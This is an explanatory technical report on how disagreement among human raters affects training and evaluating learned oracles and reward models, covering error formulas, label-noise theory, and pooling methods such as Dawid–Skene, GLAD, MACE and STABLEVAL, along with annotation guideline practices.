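Borgohain and Mariathas estimated where physicians' disagreement about medical answers came from. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation, differences between the criteria they applied accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the case-specific variation has no known cause, and it may include accidental errors as well as different readings of a case.

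Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, extend the simple error formula to allow for valid differences. In their model, a label depends on

- *μ* + *δ*, the shared reading of the item plus the rater's own stable interpretation of it
- *β*, the difficulty of the item
- *ρ*, the rater's general tendencies, such as strictness
- *σ*, momentary influences, such as tiredness.

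Raters can disagree a lot just because some are stricter than others. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater found stigma in 67% of items, while two returning raters found it in 30% and 25%. The new rater may have had a lower threshold for stigma or less experience with the task.

When Chew and colleagues applied their model to the data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, the apparent source of errors depended largely on how they defined an error. When they defined it as a departure from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between raters. When they defined it as a label that the rater later rejected, nearly all the variation they could trace was between raters.

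Chew and colleagues also modelled whether one rater would accept another's explanation. Of the variation the model could assign to a source, about 49% came from how strict the judging rater was, 40% from the item and 10% from the particular pair of raters. They conclude that individual interpretations describe the data better than a single shared truth. But the item mattered nearly as much as the judging rater's strictness, and the study had only four raters. Two raters may also agree regularly because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, so Chew and colleagues treat the pattern as evidence, but not proof, of valid differences.

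## What do disputed labels do to a learned oracle?

Disputed labels in the training set can cause the oracle to learn wrong verdicts, and those in the held-out set can make a good oracle score poorly or a poor one score well. The effect on the score is easier to calculate, and it would occur even if every training label were right.

### How wrong labels lower the score

Suppose every reply has one correct label, and each rater gives that label with probability *p*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

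*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

An oracle with true accuracy *a* agrees with a rater in the same two situations, so its measured accuracy is

*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

If raters label replies pass or fail, are right 85% of the time, and make errors independently, two of them agree on 74.5% of replies. A perfect oracle scored against one rater's labels gets only 85%, because it is marked wrong whenever the rater is wrong. An oracle that is right 90% of the time gets 78%, if its errors are also independent of the rater's.

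| Raters' accuracy | Agreement between two raters | Score of a perfect oracle | Score of a 90% oracle | Score of an 80% oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 85% | 78% | 71% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 70% | 65% |

Wrong labels also make oracles look more alike. In the bottom row, a real difference of ten percentage points appears as only five, so the company needs many more held-out labels to tell which oracle is better.

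The company cannot observe *p*, but it can calculate it from the rate *A* at which its raters agree. Solving the first formula for *p* gives *p* = ½[1 + √(2*A* − 1)]. For example, an agreement rate of 74.5% implies an accuracy of 85%.

Rare failures make the distortion worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are bad and the other 900 are good, and a rater labels 85% of each kind correctly. The rater fails 85 of the bad replies, but also 135 of the good ones. A perfect oracle fails only the 100 bad replies. Measured against this rater's labels, its precision is 85%, but its recall is only 39%, because the 135 good replies that the rater failed by mistake count as misses.

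### When the oracle shares its raters' mistakes

These formulas assume that raters are equally accurate, that all replies are equally hard to judge, and that mistakes are independent. Independence is doubtful for a learned oracle because it learned from the same raters or similar ones. If hurried raters overlook wrong delivery dates, an oracle trained on their labels will probably overlook them too, and this mistake will count as correct because the held-out labels contain it as well.

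Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that independent errors usually make the new test look worse than it is, while strongly shared errors can make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the older test detects half of all infections and has no false positives, and the new one detects 80% of infections. If the two tests' results for infected patients are independent, the new test also detects 80% of the infections that the older one found, which gives a correct estimate. If those results have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

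High agreement between raters does not prove that their labels are right. In the extreme case, all raters are wrong about the same 15% of replies, so they always agree and the formula for *p* gives their accuracy as 100%. When oracles are scored against these labels, one that copies the raters perfectly scores 100% although it is right only 85% of the time, and one that is always right scores 85%.

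The choice of comparison can also make an oracle look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that LLM judges often seemed to match or surpass people when researchers measured them against pooled labels. With a fairer human baseline, people did better overall on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

Where more than one label is defensible, the formulas no longer apply, because *p* and *a* both refer to a correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that pooling several defensible ratings into one can confound the comparison between an LLM judge and human raters. If two raters reasonably disagree about whether an apology is grovelling, an oracle that matches one rater's label is marked wrong against the other's, even though it made no mistake.

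### Random errors and a shifted boundary

Random errors do less damage in training, provided there are many labels. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 similar replies that should all fail, and each rater has a 15% chance of clicking the wrong button. About 850 of the replies will still be labeled "fail", so a classifier that learns the most common verdict for such replies learns the right one.

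More generally, if the true probability of a fail is *η* and a share *ρ* of all labels is flipped at random, the probability of a fail label becomes

*ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*)*η*.

As long as *ρ* is below one-half, this is above one-half exactly when *η* is. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) show in *Classification with imperfect training labels* that the best possible classifier therefore stays the same. In one simulation, they made only 10% of items belong to the rarer class and flipped 30% of the labels. Most labels for the rarer class were then wrong, because 30% of the larger class outnumbers 70% of the rarer one. Two common methods still came close to the lowest possible error rate when they had enough data. A third, linear discriminant analysis, did not, however many labels it received.

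The probabilities do change, which matters if the company uses a threshold other than one-half, such as 0.1 to guard against false passes. With 15% random errors, even a flawless reply gets a fail label 15% of the time. A classifier that learns these probabilities accurately would never predict a fail probability below 0.15, so with a threshold of 0.1 it would fail every reply. The right threshold would be 0.22. The company would not discover this by trying thresholds on its tuning labels if those labels contain the same errors.

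Systematic errors move the boundary between pass and fail even at a threshold of one-half. Let *u* be the share of unacceptable replies that raters wrongly pass, and *v* the share of acceptable replies that they wrongly fail. A classifier trained on their labels will fail a reply only if the true probability of a fail is above

(½ − *v*) / (1 − *u* − *v*),

according to a standard result by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. If *u* and *v* are equal, this is one-half. If lenient raters pass 40% of unacceptable replies and never fail a good one, it is 0.83, and the oracle lets through many replies that should probably fail. More labels from the same raters would only teach it this lenient standard more precisely.

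Natarajan and colleagues show that giving the two kinds of label different weights in training can restore the boundary, but the right weights depend on *u* and *v*. They suggest choosing the weights by trying several settings on spare data. However, *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that labels containing errors are not enough on their own to identify the best classifier unless there are two equally common classes. A chatbot that rarely fails does not meet this condition, so the company would need outside evidence of its raters' error rates, such as a very carefully checked sample.

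Raters' error rates can also vary with the kind of reply. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) calls this instance-dependent noise and gives the example of medical images, some of which are much harder to read than others. If raters overlook the error in most long replies that contain a wrong date, most of the labels for those replies are wrong and the oracle learns to pass them, even if the raters' overall error rate is low.

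### Swapped labels in a reward model

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons between chatbot replies, after swapping the winner and the loser in a random share of pairs. In the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of pairs swapped and stayed above 61% with 30% swapped. But the average gap between the winner's and the loser's scores halved at about 16% swapped pairs in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one. This fits the theory, in which random errors pull probabilities towards one-half before they reverse any verdict.

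To see whether it matters which labels are wrong, Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the clearest winner or the 30% with the closest scores. Swapping the clear pairs reversed 23% of the smaller model's preferences, and swapping the close pairs reversed 40%. Swapping half of all pairs at random reversed 44%. Raters are also most likely to disagree on close pairs, but they would hardly get every one wrong, so the experiment probably overstates the harm.

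Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 messages, and scored the choices with the model trained on unswapped labels. The model trained with half the pairs swapped did no better than a random pick. But its own scores rose as it had more replies to choose from, so a company that looked only at those scores would have seen an improvement. Its scores also correlated more strongly with reply length (0.39 instead of 0.16).

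Wu's percentages describe errors added to HH-RLHF labels that were already disputed. Wu cites 63% agreement between raters and researchers for this dataset, which would make a single label about 75% accurate under the simple formula. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, compared with 4% in HelpSteer. Nobody knows the correct labels, and some of these "errors" may be defensible preferences.

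Raters may not notice a wrong label even when they look at it again. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two replies and then had to justify their choice. In 200 cases, the screen presented the rejected reply as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and one praised the reply they had rejected as "specific and accurate".

### One wrong answer in twenty

Random errors average out only if there are enough labels, and Learn2Fix uses at most 20. Geethal and colleagues tested what happens when some of those labels are wrong. They used decision trees, the same 552 programs and a limit of 20 questions, and made 5%, 10% or 20% of the answers (one, two or four) wrong at random points in the process. These rates are realistic, since one participant in their pilot had made two mistakes.

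A single wrong answer lowered the precision of fail verdicts by 10% for the median program. Recall fell too, as did precision and recall for passing tests, but by less. Wrong answers also made the tool worse at choosing which tests to ask about. For the median program, the share of generated failing tests it asked about fell from 77% with no wrong answers to less than half with four. The share of its questions that were about failing tests fell from 62% to below 50% with two wrong answers.

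Wrong labels harmed program repair the most. Geethal and colleagues gave the labelled tests to two automatic repair tools, GenProg and Angelix. GenProg repaired a median of 16% of the programs when the labels were correct, but only 1% when one label in twenty was wrong. Angelix's repair rate fell much less.

The difference comes largely from how the tools look for the faulty line. GenProg gives a line a suspicion score of 1 if only failing tests run it, and 0.1 if even one passing test does. Suppose eight failing tests and no passing tests run the faulty line. If the user labels one of the eight as passing, the score drops from 1 to 0.1, and GenProg may change other lines instead. Angelix divides the number of failing tests that run the line by the number of tests that either run it or fail. In this example, the Angelix score drops only from 1 to 7/8.

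The few patches that GenProg still produced were also worse, passing fewer held-out tests than patches based on the test sets that came with the programs. Angelix's patches remained better than those baseline patches, but they declined significantly once two answers were wrong.

#### Why an early mistake spreads

Suppose the triangle program classifies (3,3,1) as equilateral and the user absent-mindedly labels this output correct early on. Learn2Fix builds new tests only from failing ones, so it will not build any from (3,3,1) and will generate fewer triangles like it. The oracle also learns that such triangles pass, which makes the tool less likely to query the user about the ones it does generate. As a result, the user may never see the evidence that would correct the mistake.

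The opposite mistake, labelling a correct output as failing, wastes questions because the tool starts changing that test and asks the user about its neighbours, most of which pass. Either mistake does more harm early on, when there are few other labels to outweigh it.

Because the decision tree fits every training label, it also fits the wrong ones. If (5,5,1) is wrongly labelled "pass" while similar triangles are correctly labelled "fail", the tree has to add a rule that separates (5,5,1) from those triangles, and this rule may also pass other triangles that should fail. A classifier that can ignore a few labels might ignore this one, so the decision tree could stop outperforming the other classifiers when some labels are wrong. Geethal and colleagues did not test this.

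The same can happen with a fine-tuned language model. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that reward models tend to memorise wrong patterns in their training data. With thousands of labels, the company at least has a chance to stop training before the model learns every exception.

### Asking about uncertain cases

The wrong answers in the Learn2Fix experiment occurred at random, but when labels are disputed, the choice of questions can itself increase the share of unreliable answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) points out that active learning usually assumes that each example has one correct label and that the person who answers always gives it. The paper found that even research on unreliable answers mostly kept the first assumption and treated all disagreement as error.

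Suppose the learner selects the replies whose predicted probability of failing is closest to 0.5 and sends them to raters. Some of these replies mention customs fees, a topic new to the oracle. Others contain very formal apologies, which half the raters pass and half fail. After a dozen labels, the oracle can classify the customs-fee replies, and the learner stops selecting them. The correct estimate for the apologies remains 0.5 however many labels are collected, so the learner keeps selecting them. Contested replies therefore take up a growing share of the labeling requests.

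Dorner and colleagues may have encountered this when they rechecked the pairs of comments their classifier was least certain about. They overturned nearly half of the labels, but the classifier's bias could also have contributed to that result.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight models to name the emotion in photographs of faces, using the majority label from up to ten raters for each photograph. They then compared the models' answers on 3,572 new photographs with the raters' labels.

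| | Raters unanimous | Raters divided | Share with divided raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models agree | 815 | 1,195 | 59% |
| Models disagree | 186 | 1,376 | 88% |
| All photographs | 1,001 | 2,571 | 72% |

A photograph counted as contested if even one rater dissented. Choosing photographs on which the models disagreed would give a learner contested items 88% of the time, compared with 72% for a random choice. It would also miss nearly half of all contested items, because the models agreed on them. Across the measures that Singh and Pakrashi tried, the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.55. Uncertainty can therefore help a learner find contested items, but not reliably. The figures for generated text could be quite different.

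The company can reduce the problem by giving some of the uncertain replies to a second rater. If the two raters agree on the customs replies, more labels of that kind will help. If they keep disagreeing about the apologies, more single labels will mostly reflect which rater happened to answer. Gruber and colleagues therefore want active learning to choose the rater as well as the item. The company should also choose the replies for its held-out set at random, since a set chosen for uncertainty would contain too many contested items to represent the chatbot's normal output.

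### When the minority is consistent

Majority labels remove the visible conflict, but they can be identical in two very different situations. Suppose five raters label 100 replies that contain long apologies, and each reply gets three passes and two fails. The two raters who failed a reply might vary from one reply to the next, which would suggest borderline replies or careless raters. Or the same two raters might have failed all 100 because they find such apologies insincere. In both cases, all 100 replies get the majority label "pass".

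A classifier trained on these labels learns a fail probability near zero. If the company had instead sent each reply to one randomly chosen rater, about 40 of the 100 labels would be fails, and the classifier would learn a probability near 0.4. With a threshold of 0.1, it would fail these replies instead of passing them. The company would not notice the lost disagreement by testing on held-out labels pooled in the same way, because the oracle would match all of them.

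The two raters may also know something the others do not. If they fail every reply that promises Friday delivery because the courier does not work on Fridays, the majority label is systematically wrong for those replies. Adding raters who do not know the courier's timetable would make the majority larger.

The majority label can depend on which raters the company hires. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe. If these shares held for new raters, a panel of three Black raters would label the reply "unsafe" by majority vote 78% of the time, and a panel of three White raters 30% of the time. Majority voting would therefore widen the gap between the groups from 34 percentage points to 48, and the oracle would receive only each panel's majority label, with no record of the disagreement.

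## Can disputed labels be combined into one by calculation?

The simplest way to turn several labels into one pooled label is a majority vote. Suppose each rater is right 85% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three raters are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94.

With five raters, the majority is right 97% of the time.

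Shared mistakes can cancel most of this gain. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the replies, but only 45% of the time on the rest, which promise delivery on a day when the courier does not work. Their average accuracy is still 85%, but a majority of three is now right on only 88% of replies, and so is a majority of five. With very many raters, the majority's accuracy would fall to 80%, because it would be right about every easy reply and wrong about every hard one. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) mentions a collection of texts in which raters marking names tended to miss the same hard ones.

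### Giving better raters more weight

A majority vote also counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Suppose a rater who is right 95% of the time fails a reply, and two raters who are right 65% of the time pass it. Before anyone looks at the reply, it is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is bad, these three labels have a probability of 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.116. If it is good, they have a probability of 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.021. The probability that the reply is bad is therefore

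0.116 / (0.116 + 0.021) = 0.85,

although the majority passed it.

This is a weighted vote in which a rater with accuracy *p* has weight ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The weight is 2.94 for the best rater and 0.62 for each of the others, so it would take five of the weaker raters to outvote the best one. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only 10% of the chatbot's replies are bad, the same three labels give a probability of 0.38, and "pass" becomes the better guess.

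A single accuracy figure does not describe a lenient rater well. Suppose a rater fails 40% of bad replies and 2% of good ones. A fail from this rater multiplies the odds that the reply is bad by 20, while a pass lowers them by only about 40%. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a biased rater can often disagree with the others and still provide a lot of information. A rater who fails 10% of replies regardless of their quality provides none, and the calculation gives those labels no weight.

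### The Dawid–Skene model

The company usually does not know how accurate its raters are. It could count each rater's mistakes if it had the correct labels, and it could work out the most probable labels if it knew each rater's error rate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the labels and the error rates together. They were interested in medical records, and a well-known data set from their work contains five anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients on a four-point scale (*Anaesthetist ratings for patient suitability for surgery*).

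The model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each rater *j* has an error table, in which θⱼ(*k*, *l*) is the probability that the rater gives label *l* to an item whose true label is *k*. πₖ is the share of items whose true label is *k*. The model also assumes that, given an item's true label, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

The method starts from a guess, such as the share of raters who chose each label, and then alternates between two steps. One step uses the current probabilities to estimate the error tables:

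θⱼ(*k*, *l*) = [sum of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over items that rater *j* labelled *l*] / [sum of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all items that rater *j* labelled].

Here *q*ᵢ(*k*) is the current probability that the true label of item *i* is *k*. The average of *q*ᵢ(*k*) over all items gives πₖ. The other step uses the error tables to update the probabilities:

*q*ᵢ(*k*) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ).

In this formula, *y*ᵢⱼ is the label that rater *j* gave item *i*, ∏ means the raters' probabilities are multiplied together, and ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1 for each item. This is the weighted vote from the previous example, with estimated error rates in place of known ones. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

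### One round by hand

Suppose three raters label six replies. The last column shows the result of one round.

| Reply | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Share of fails | Probability that the reply is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass | 2/3 | 0.83 |
| 3 | Fail | Fail | Pass | 2/3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/3 | 0.10 |
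| 6 | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1/3 | 0.29 |

The shares of fails serve as the first guess. They add up to 3, so the method starts by assuming that half of the six replies are bad. Rater A failed replies 1, 2 and 3, whose shares add up to 7/3. The estimated probability that A fails a bad reply is therefore 7/3 divided by 3, or 7/9. The same calculation for each rater gives these estimates:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
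|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a bad reply | 7/9 | 8/9 | 4/9 |
| Passes a good reply | 7/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |

For reply 5, which A and B passed and C failed, the second step compares

- bad: 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/9 × 4/9
- good: 1/2 × 7/9 × 5/9 × 2/9.

The ratio is 8 to 70, so the probability that reply 5 is bad is 8/78, or 0.10. Replies 5 and 6 each received one fail, but reply 6 now has a probability of 0.29. They differ mainly because rater B, who rarely passes a bad reply, passed reply 5.

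If the company continues for about ten more rounds, the probability that reply 6 is bad rises above one-half, and it then keeps rising towards 1. The method ends up treating B as infallible and overruling the other two raters on reply 6, although six replies are far too few to justify this.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) report in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that this procedure often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which usually aren't plausible. Their software guards against such estimates by adding the equivalent of eight imaginary labels, 60% of them correct, to each row of a rater's error table. It also offers a version that shares information between raters, which keeps estimates for raters with few labels closer to the average.

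Longer rating scales make the problem worse because they add unknown numbers to each rater's error table. A pass-or-fail table has two, while a table for scores from 1 to 5 has 20. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes simpler versions of the model because the full one can fit chance patterns in the data.

Known answers also help, because with only two raters, the labels alone cannot show who is right when they disagree. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene method to combine labels from two language models, and took its starting estimates from 400 items that people had labelled. The company could have a few hundred replies checked carefully, at least for questions that have a definite answer.

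### Difficult items and careless raters

The basic model gives a rater the same error rates on every item. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) present in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, lets accuracy depend on the item as well. The probability that a rater gives the right label is

1 / (1 + exp(−*αβ*)),

where *α* is the rater's skill and *β* is how easy the item is. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 95% of the time when *β* is 1.5, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.2. The method estimates skill, difficulty and the true labels together. A mistake on a hard item then counts less against a rater than a mistake on an easy one.

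In a simulation by Whitehill and colleagues where half the items were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. They report that good raters outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but the error rates only make sense if bad raters outnumbered good ones by that ratio, because a majority vote with 48 good raters out of 50 would almost never have been wrong.

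GLAD cannot fix the courier example. Unless a rater's skill is negative, the formula gives them at least a 50% chance of being right on each item, so the model cannot represent good raters who are mostly wrong about one kind of reply.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for handling raters who don't try. The method assumes that on each item a rater either gives the correct label or ignores the item and follows a habit, such as always clicking "pass". It estimates how often each rater ignores the item and what the habit is. For a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per rater instead of 20. The researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume that anyone who tries is right.

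Both papers compared their method with majority vote on labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They treated experts' answers as correct.

| Task | Items | Raters | Majority vote | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a smile shows enjoyment or is only social | 160 | 20 | 72% | 78% (GLAD) |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 800 | 164 | 90% | 93% (MACE) |
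| How two events relate in time | 462 | 76 | 93% | 94% (MACE) |
| Which meaning of a word is intended | 177 | 34 | 99% | 99% (MACE) |

The gain of six percentage points for smiles comes from ten photographs. For word meanings, almost every rater was right, so there was nothing to gain. MACE was more useful for finding doubtful labels. When Hovy and colleagues left out the 10% of items with the least certain labels, accuracy rose from 93% to 95% for the statements and from 94% to 97% for the events. The company could give replies with uncertain labels to an expert, or ask its raters to discuss them.

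### Ranking systems with STABLEVAL

A company may also want to know which of several chatbots is best, and the answer can change with the raters it happens to hire. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the Dawid–Skene error tables for this purpose but don't round the probabilities to a single label. An item earns

credit = Σₖ *q*ᵢ(*k*) *v*(*k*),

where *v*(*k*) is the value of label *k*. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, reply 6 earns 0.71 after the first round, while a majority vote would give it 1. A system's score is its average credit.

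The researchers tested STABLEVAL on labels for six language models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. The 65 raters were unanimous on only 17% of the answers. When the researchers ranked the models repeatedly using random subsets of raters, the standard deviation of a model's position averaged 0.26 places with majority vote, 0.22 with rounded Dawid–Skene labels and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all the raters, the three methods ranked the models in the same order.

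The other three data sets offer little support for the method. Two of them compared only two systems each, and every method gave a perfectly stable ranking. On the third, which had 39 medical summaries and two raters, STABLEVAL's rankings were less stable than those of majority vote (0.59 places against 0.50).

In simulations, the researchers knew the true scores, so they could measure the error directly. The table shows the average squared error of a system's score, multiplied by 1,000.

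| Simulation | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per item | 4.8 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 5 labels per item | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 labels per item | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 40% of raters hostile | 8.4 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

With three labels per item, STABLEVAL has a higher error than majority vote, although Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that its error is consistently lower. Dawid–Skene has the lowest error in every row. The choice of method affected the systems' ranking less than their scores. Even with 40% hostile raters, majority vote ranked the systems with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL. Majority vote may be good enough for a company whose raters are careful and mostly agree.

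### What if there is no single true label?

All these methods assume that each item has one true label. The simulations build this assumption in, and the real comparisons rely on expert answers, so neither can show what happens when raters have different but defensible standards.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested this by applying the Dawid–Skene model to the safety labels for the 350 DICES conversations. Although the raters often disagreed, the model gave one label a probability above 99% for 98% of the conversations. Its error tables put raters' accuracy at about 80% on unsafe replies but only 50% to 61% on safe ones, which is little better than chance. The model can only account for the many "unsafe" labels on replies it classed as safe by treating them as rater errors.

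The certainty follows from the independence assumption. Suppose 100 raters, each right 75% of the time, split 60 to 40. Each extra vote for the larger side multiplies the odds by 3, so a lead of 20 votes gives odds of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. But if the assumptions were true, about 75 of the 100 raters should have agreed, and a 60 to 40 split would be very rare. Many close splits are therefore a sign that the model does not fit the company's raters, even if the resulting labels look certain.

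This model gives less weight to the labels of a consistent minority. Two of the five raters failed all 100 replies with long apologies, while the other three passed them. Suppose all five agreed on another 900 replies, 800 good and 100 bad. Starting from the majority labels, the model estimates that the two strict raters wrongly fail 100 of 900 good replies, or 11%, and that the other three make no mistakes. It then gives less weight to a fail from either strict rater on every other reply, including one with a delivery date that only those two know is wrong.

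Some companies go further and remove raters with low reliability scores. *Balancing Quality and Variation* tested this on DICES and on a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, where earlier checks had identified 15% and 19% of the raters, respectively, as careless. The researchers ranked raters by MACE's estimates, by average kappa with the others and by a CrowdTruth quality score. All three methods often removed people who sincerely disagreed. Once a method had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters.

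Most careless raters looked much like other raters. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, which can produce high agreement with others if that answer is the most common one. Attention checks and working times may therefore be better signs of carelessness than disagreement is.

Defenders of the Dawid–Skene model can reasonably object to Kohli's test, which compared the model's labels with the full spread of raters' answers. Kohli concedes that, if a true label exists, this comparison penalises the model for estimating it, as it is designed to do. The test also used only the simplest version of the model and only two possible labels. Majority vote also discards the minority's view, and it doesn't estimate raters' reliability. Low agreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, either. When Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels for each use of a word,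 the model estimated most meanings with high certainty, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly.

That certainty is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, as the DICES result shows. The model suits questions of fact, such as whether a reply gives the correct delivery date. It will also return a confident answer about whether an apology is grovelling, but for that kind of question the company may do better to keep the whole distribution of labels.

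### More labels per reply or more replies?

Suppose the company wants one final label per reply and can pay for 3,000 individual labels. If raters are right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, the company can get 85% accuracy on 3,000 replies with one rater each, 94% on 1,000 replies by taking the majority of three raters, or 97% on 600 replies by taking the majority of five.

For training, the first option is usually best when errors are random. A label that is wrong with probability *ρ* carries roughly (1 − 2*ρ*)² as much information about how often replies fail as a correct label does, so the 3,000 single labels are worth about 1,470 correct ones, the 1,000 majority labels about 770, and the 600 about 540. The formula assumes that about half the replies are bad and that the company knows the error rate. Training on more replies also exposes the oracle to more kinds of failure.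 The first option's advantage shrinks if the oracle memorises individual labels, as Learn2Fix's decision trees do.

Measurement is different, because wrong labels distort a score no matter how many replies the company collects. In simulations by Bonagiri and colleagues, increasing the labels per item from three to nine reduced the squared error of majority-vote scores by a factor of 4.4. Tripling the number of items instead could have reduced it by a factor of three at most, because more items reduce only random variation.

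Raters' habits can make extra labels even more valuable. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best balance between the number of raters per item and the number of items when testing for a difference between two systems. When the analysis accounted for how the same rater behaved across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES and from 9 to 20 for a collection of toxicity labels. The total number of labels needed also rose. These numbers are for reliably detecting differences in contested material, and a company that only wants to train an oracle can manage with far fewer.

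Replies don't all need the same number of labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that chooses which images to relabel so that as many as possible reach a set level of confidence. A simpler version is to get two labels for each reply and ask a third rater only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because a third label cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. If raters are right 85% of the time, 1,000 replies take about 2,255 labels instead of 3,000.

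## Can raters be brought to agree by discussion or clearer instructions?

Pooling methods take the raters' labels as they are. The company can also try to reduce disagreement by giving raters more precise instructions or having them discuss the replies they labelled differently. Whether it should do so depends on what it wants the labels to record.

### One policy or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one written policy, whatever they think of it, so the company would ask them, "Does this apology meet our guidelines?" In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so it would ask, "Do you find this apology grovelling?"

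When two raters in a prescriptive project apply the same policy and reach different verdicts, either someone misapplied the policy or it does not settle the case, and the company can fix both problems. In a descriptive project, raters report their own views, so their disagreement may be what the company wanted to find out. One of them may also have made a mistake, but there is no policy to check the labels against. A low kappa is therefore a warning about quality in a prescriptive project, but in a descriptive one it may only show that the question is subjective.

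Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, varying only the instructions.

| Instructions | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

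The short definition made no difference to agreement. Raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their personal views, probably because they also relied on their own views. The detailed guidelines raised agreement, but the experiment only shows that people can apply a policy consistently. Some raters in that group may have thought the policy was wrong.

Strict guidelines would hide differences of opinion. The company needs to know about those differences if its oracle predicts whether customers will find an apology insincere, but not if the oracle enforces refund rules. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to choose one approach openly. Otherwise the labels neither measure opinion properly nor follow one policy.

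### The usual procedures

Prescriptive projects often start with a pilot, in which several raters label the same items and the team revises the guidelines where they disagree. Raters who join later first label items with known answers. If their labels don't match, the team can retrain them, but *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends improving the guidelines instead. The process can be short. In *Agora* (2026), two raters scored 12 statements, discussed their disagreements and revised the rubric, then did this twice more.

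Rating guidelines often need revision. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, cites a review of guidelines for human raters in language research, which found that 77% had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear scale or a missing edge case.

In *How2Everything* (2026), raters looked for critical failures in how-to instructions written by AI. A pilot with 300 labels showed that many raters either treated every difference from a reference text as critical or missed obvious failures in fluent writing. The researchers then gave candidates a short test and hired the three who best understood the task. Such a test can raise agreement by excluding people who misunderstood the definition of a critical failure. It may also raise agreement by excluding people who understood the definition but would count different failures as critical.

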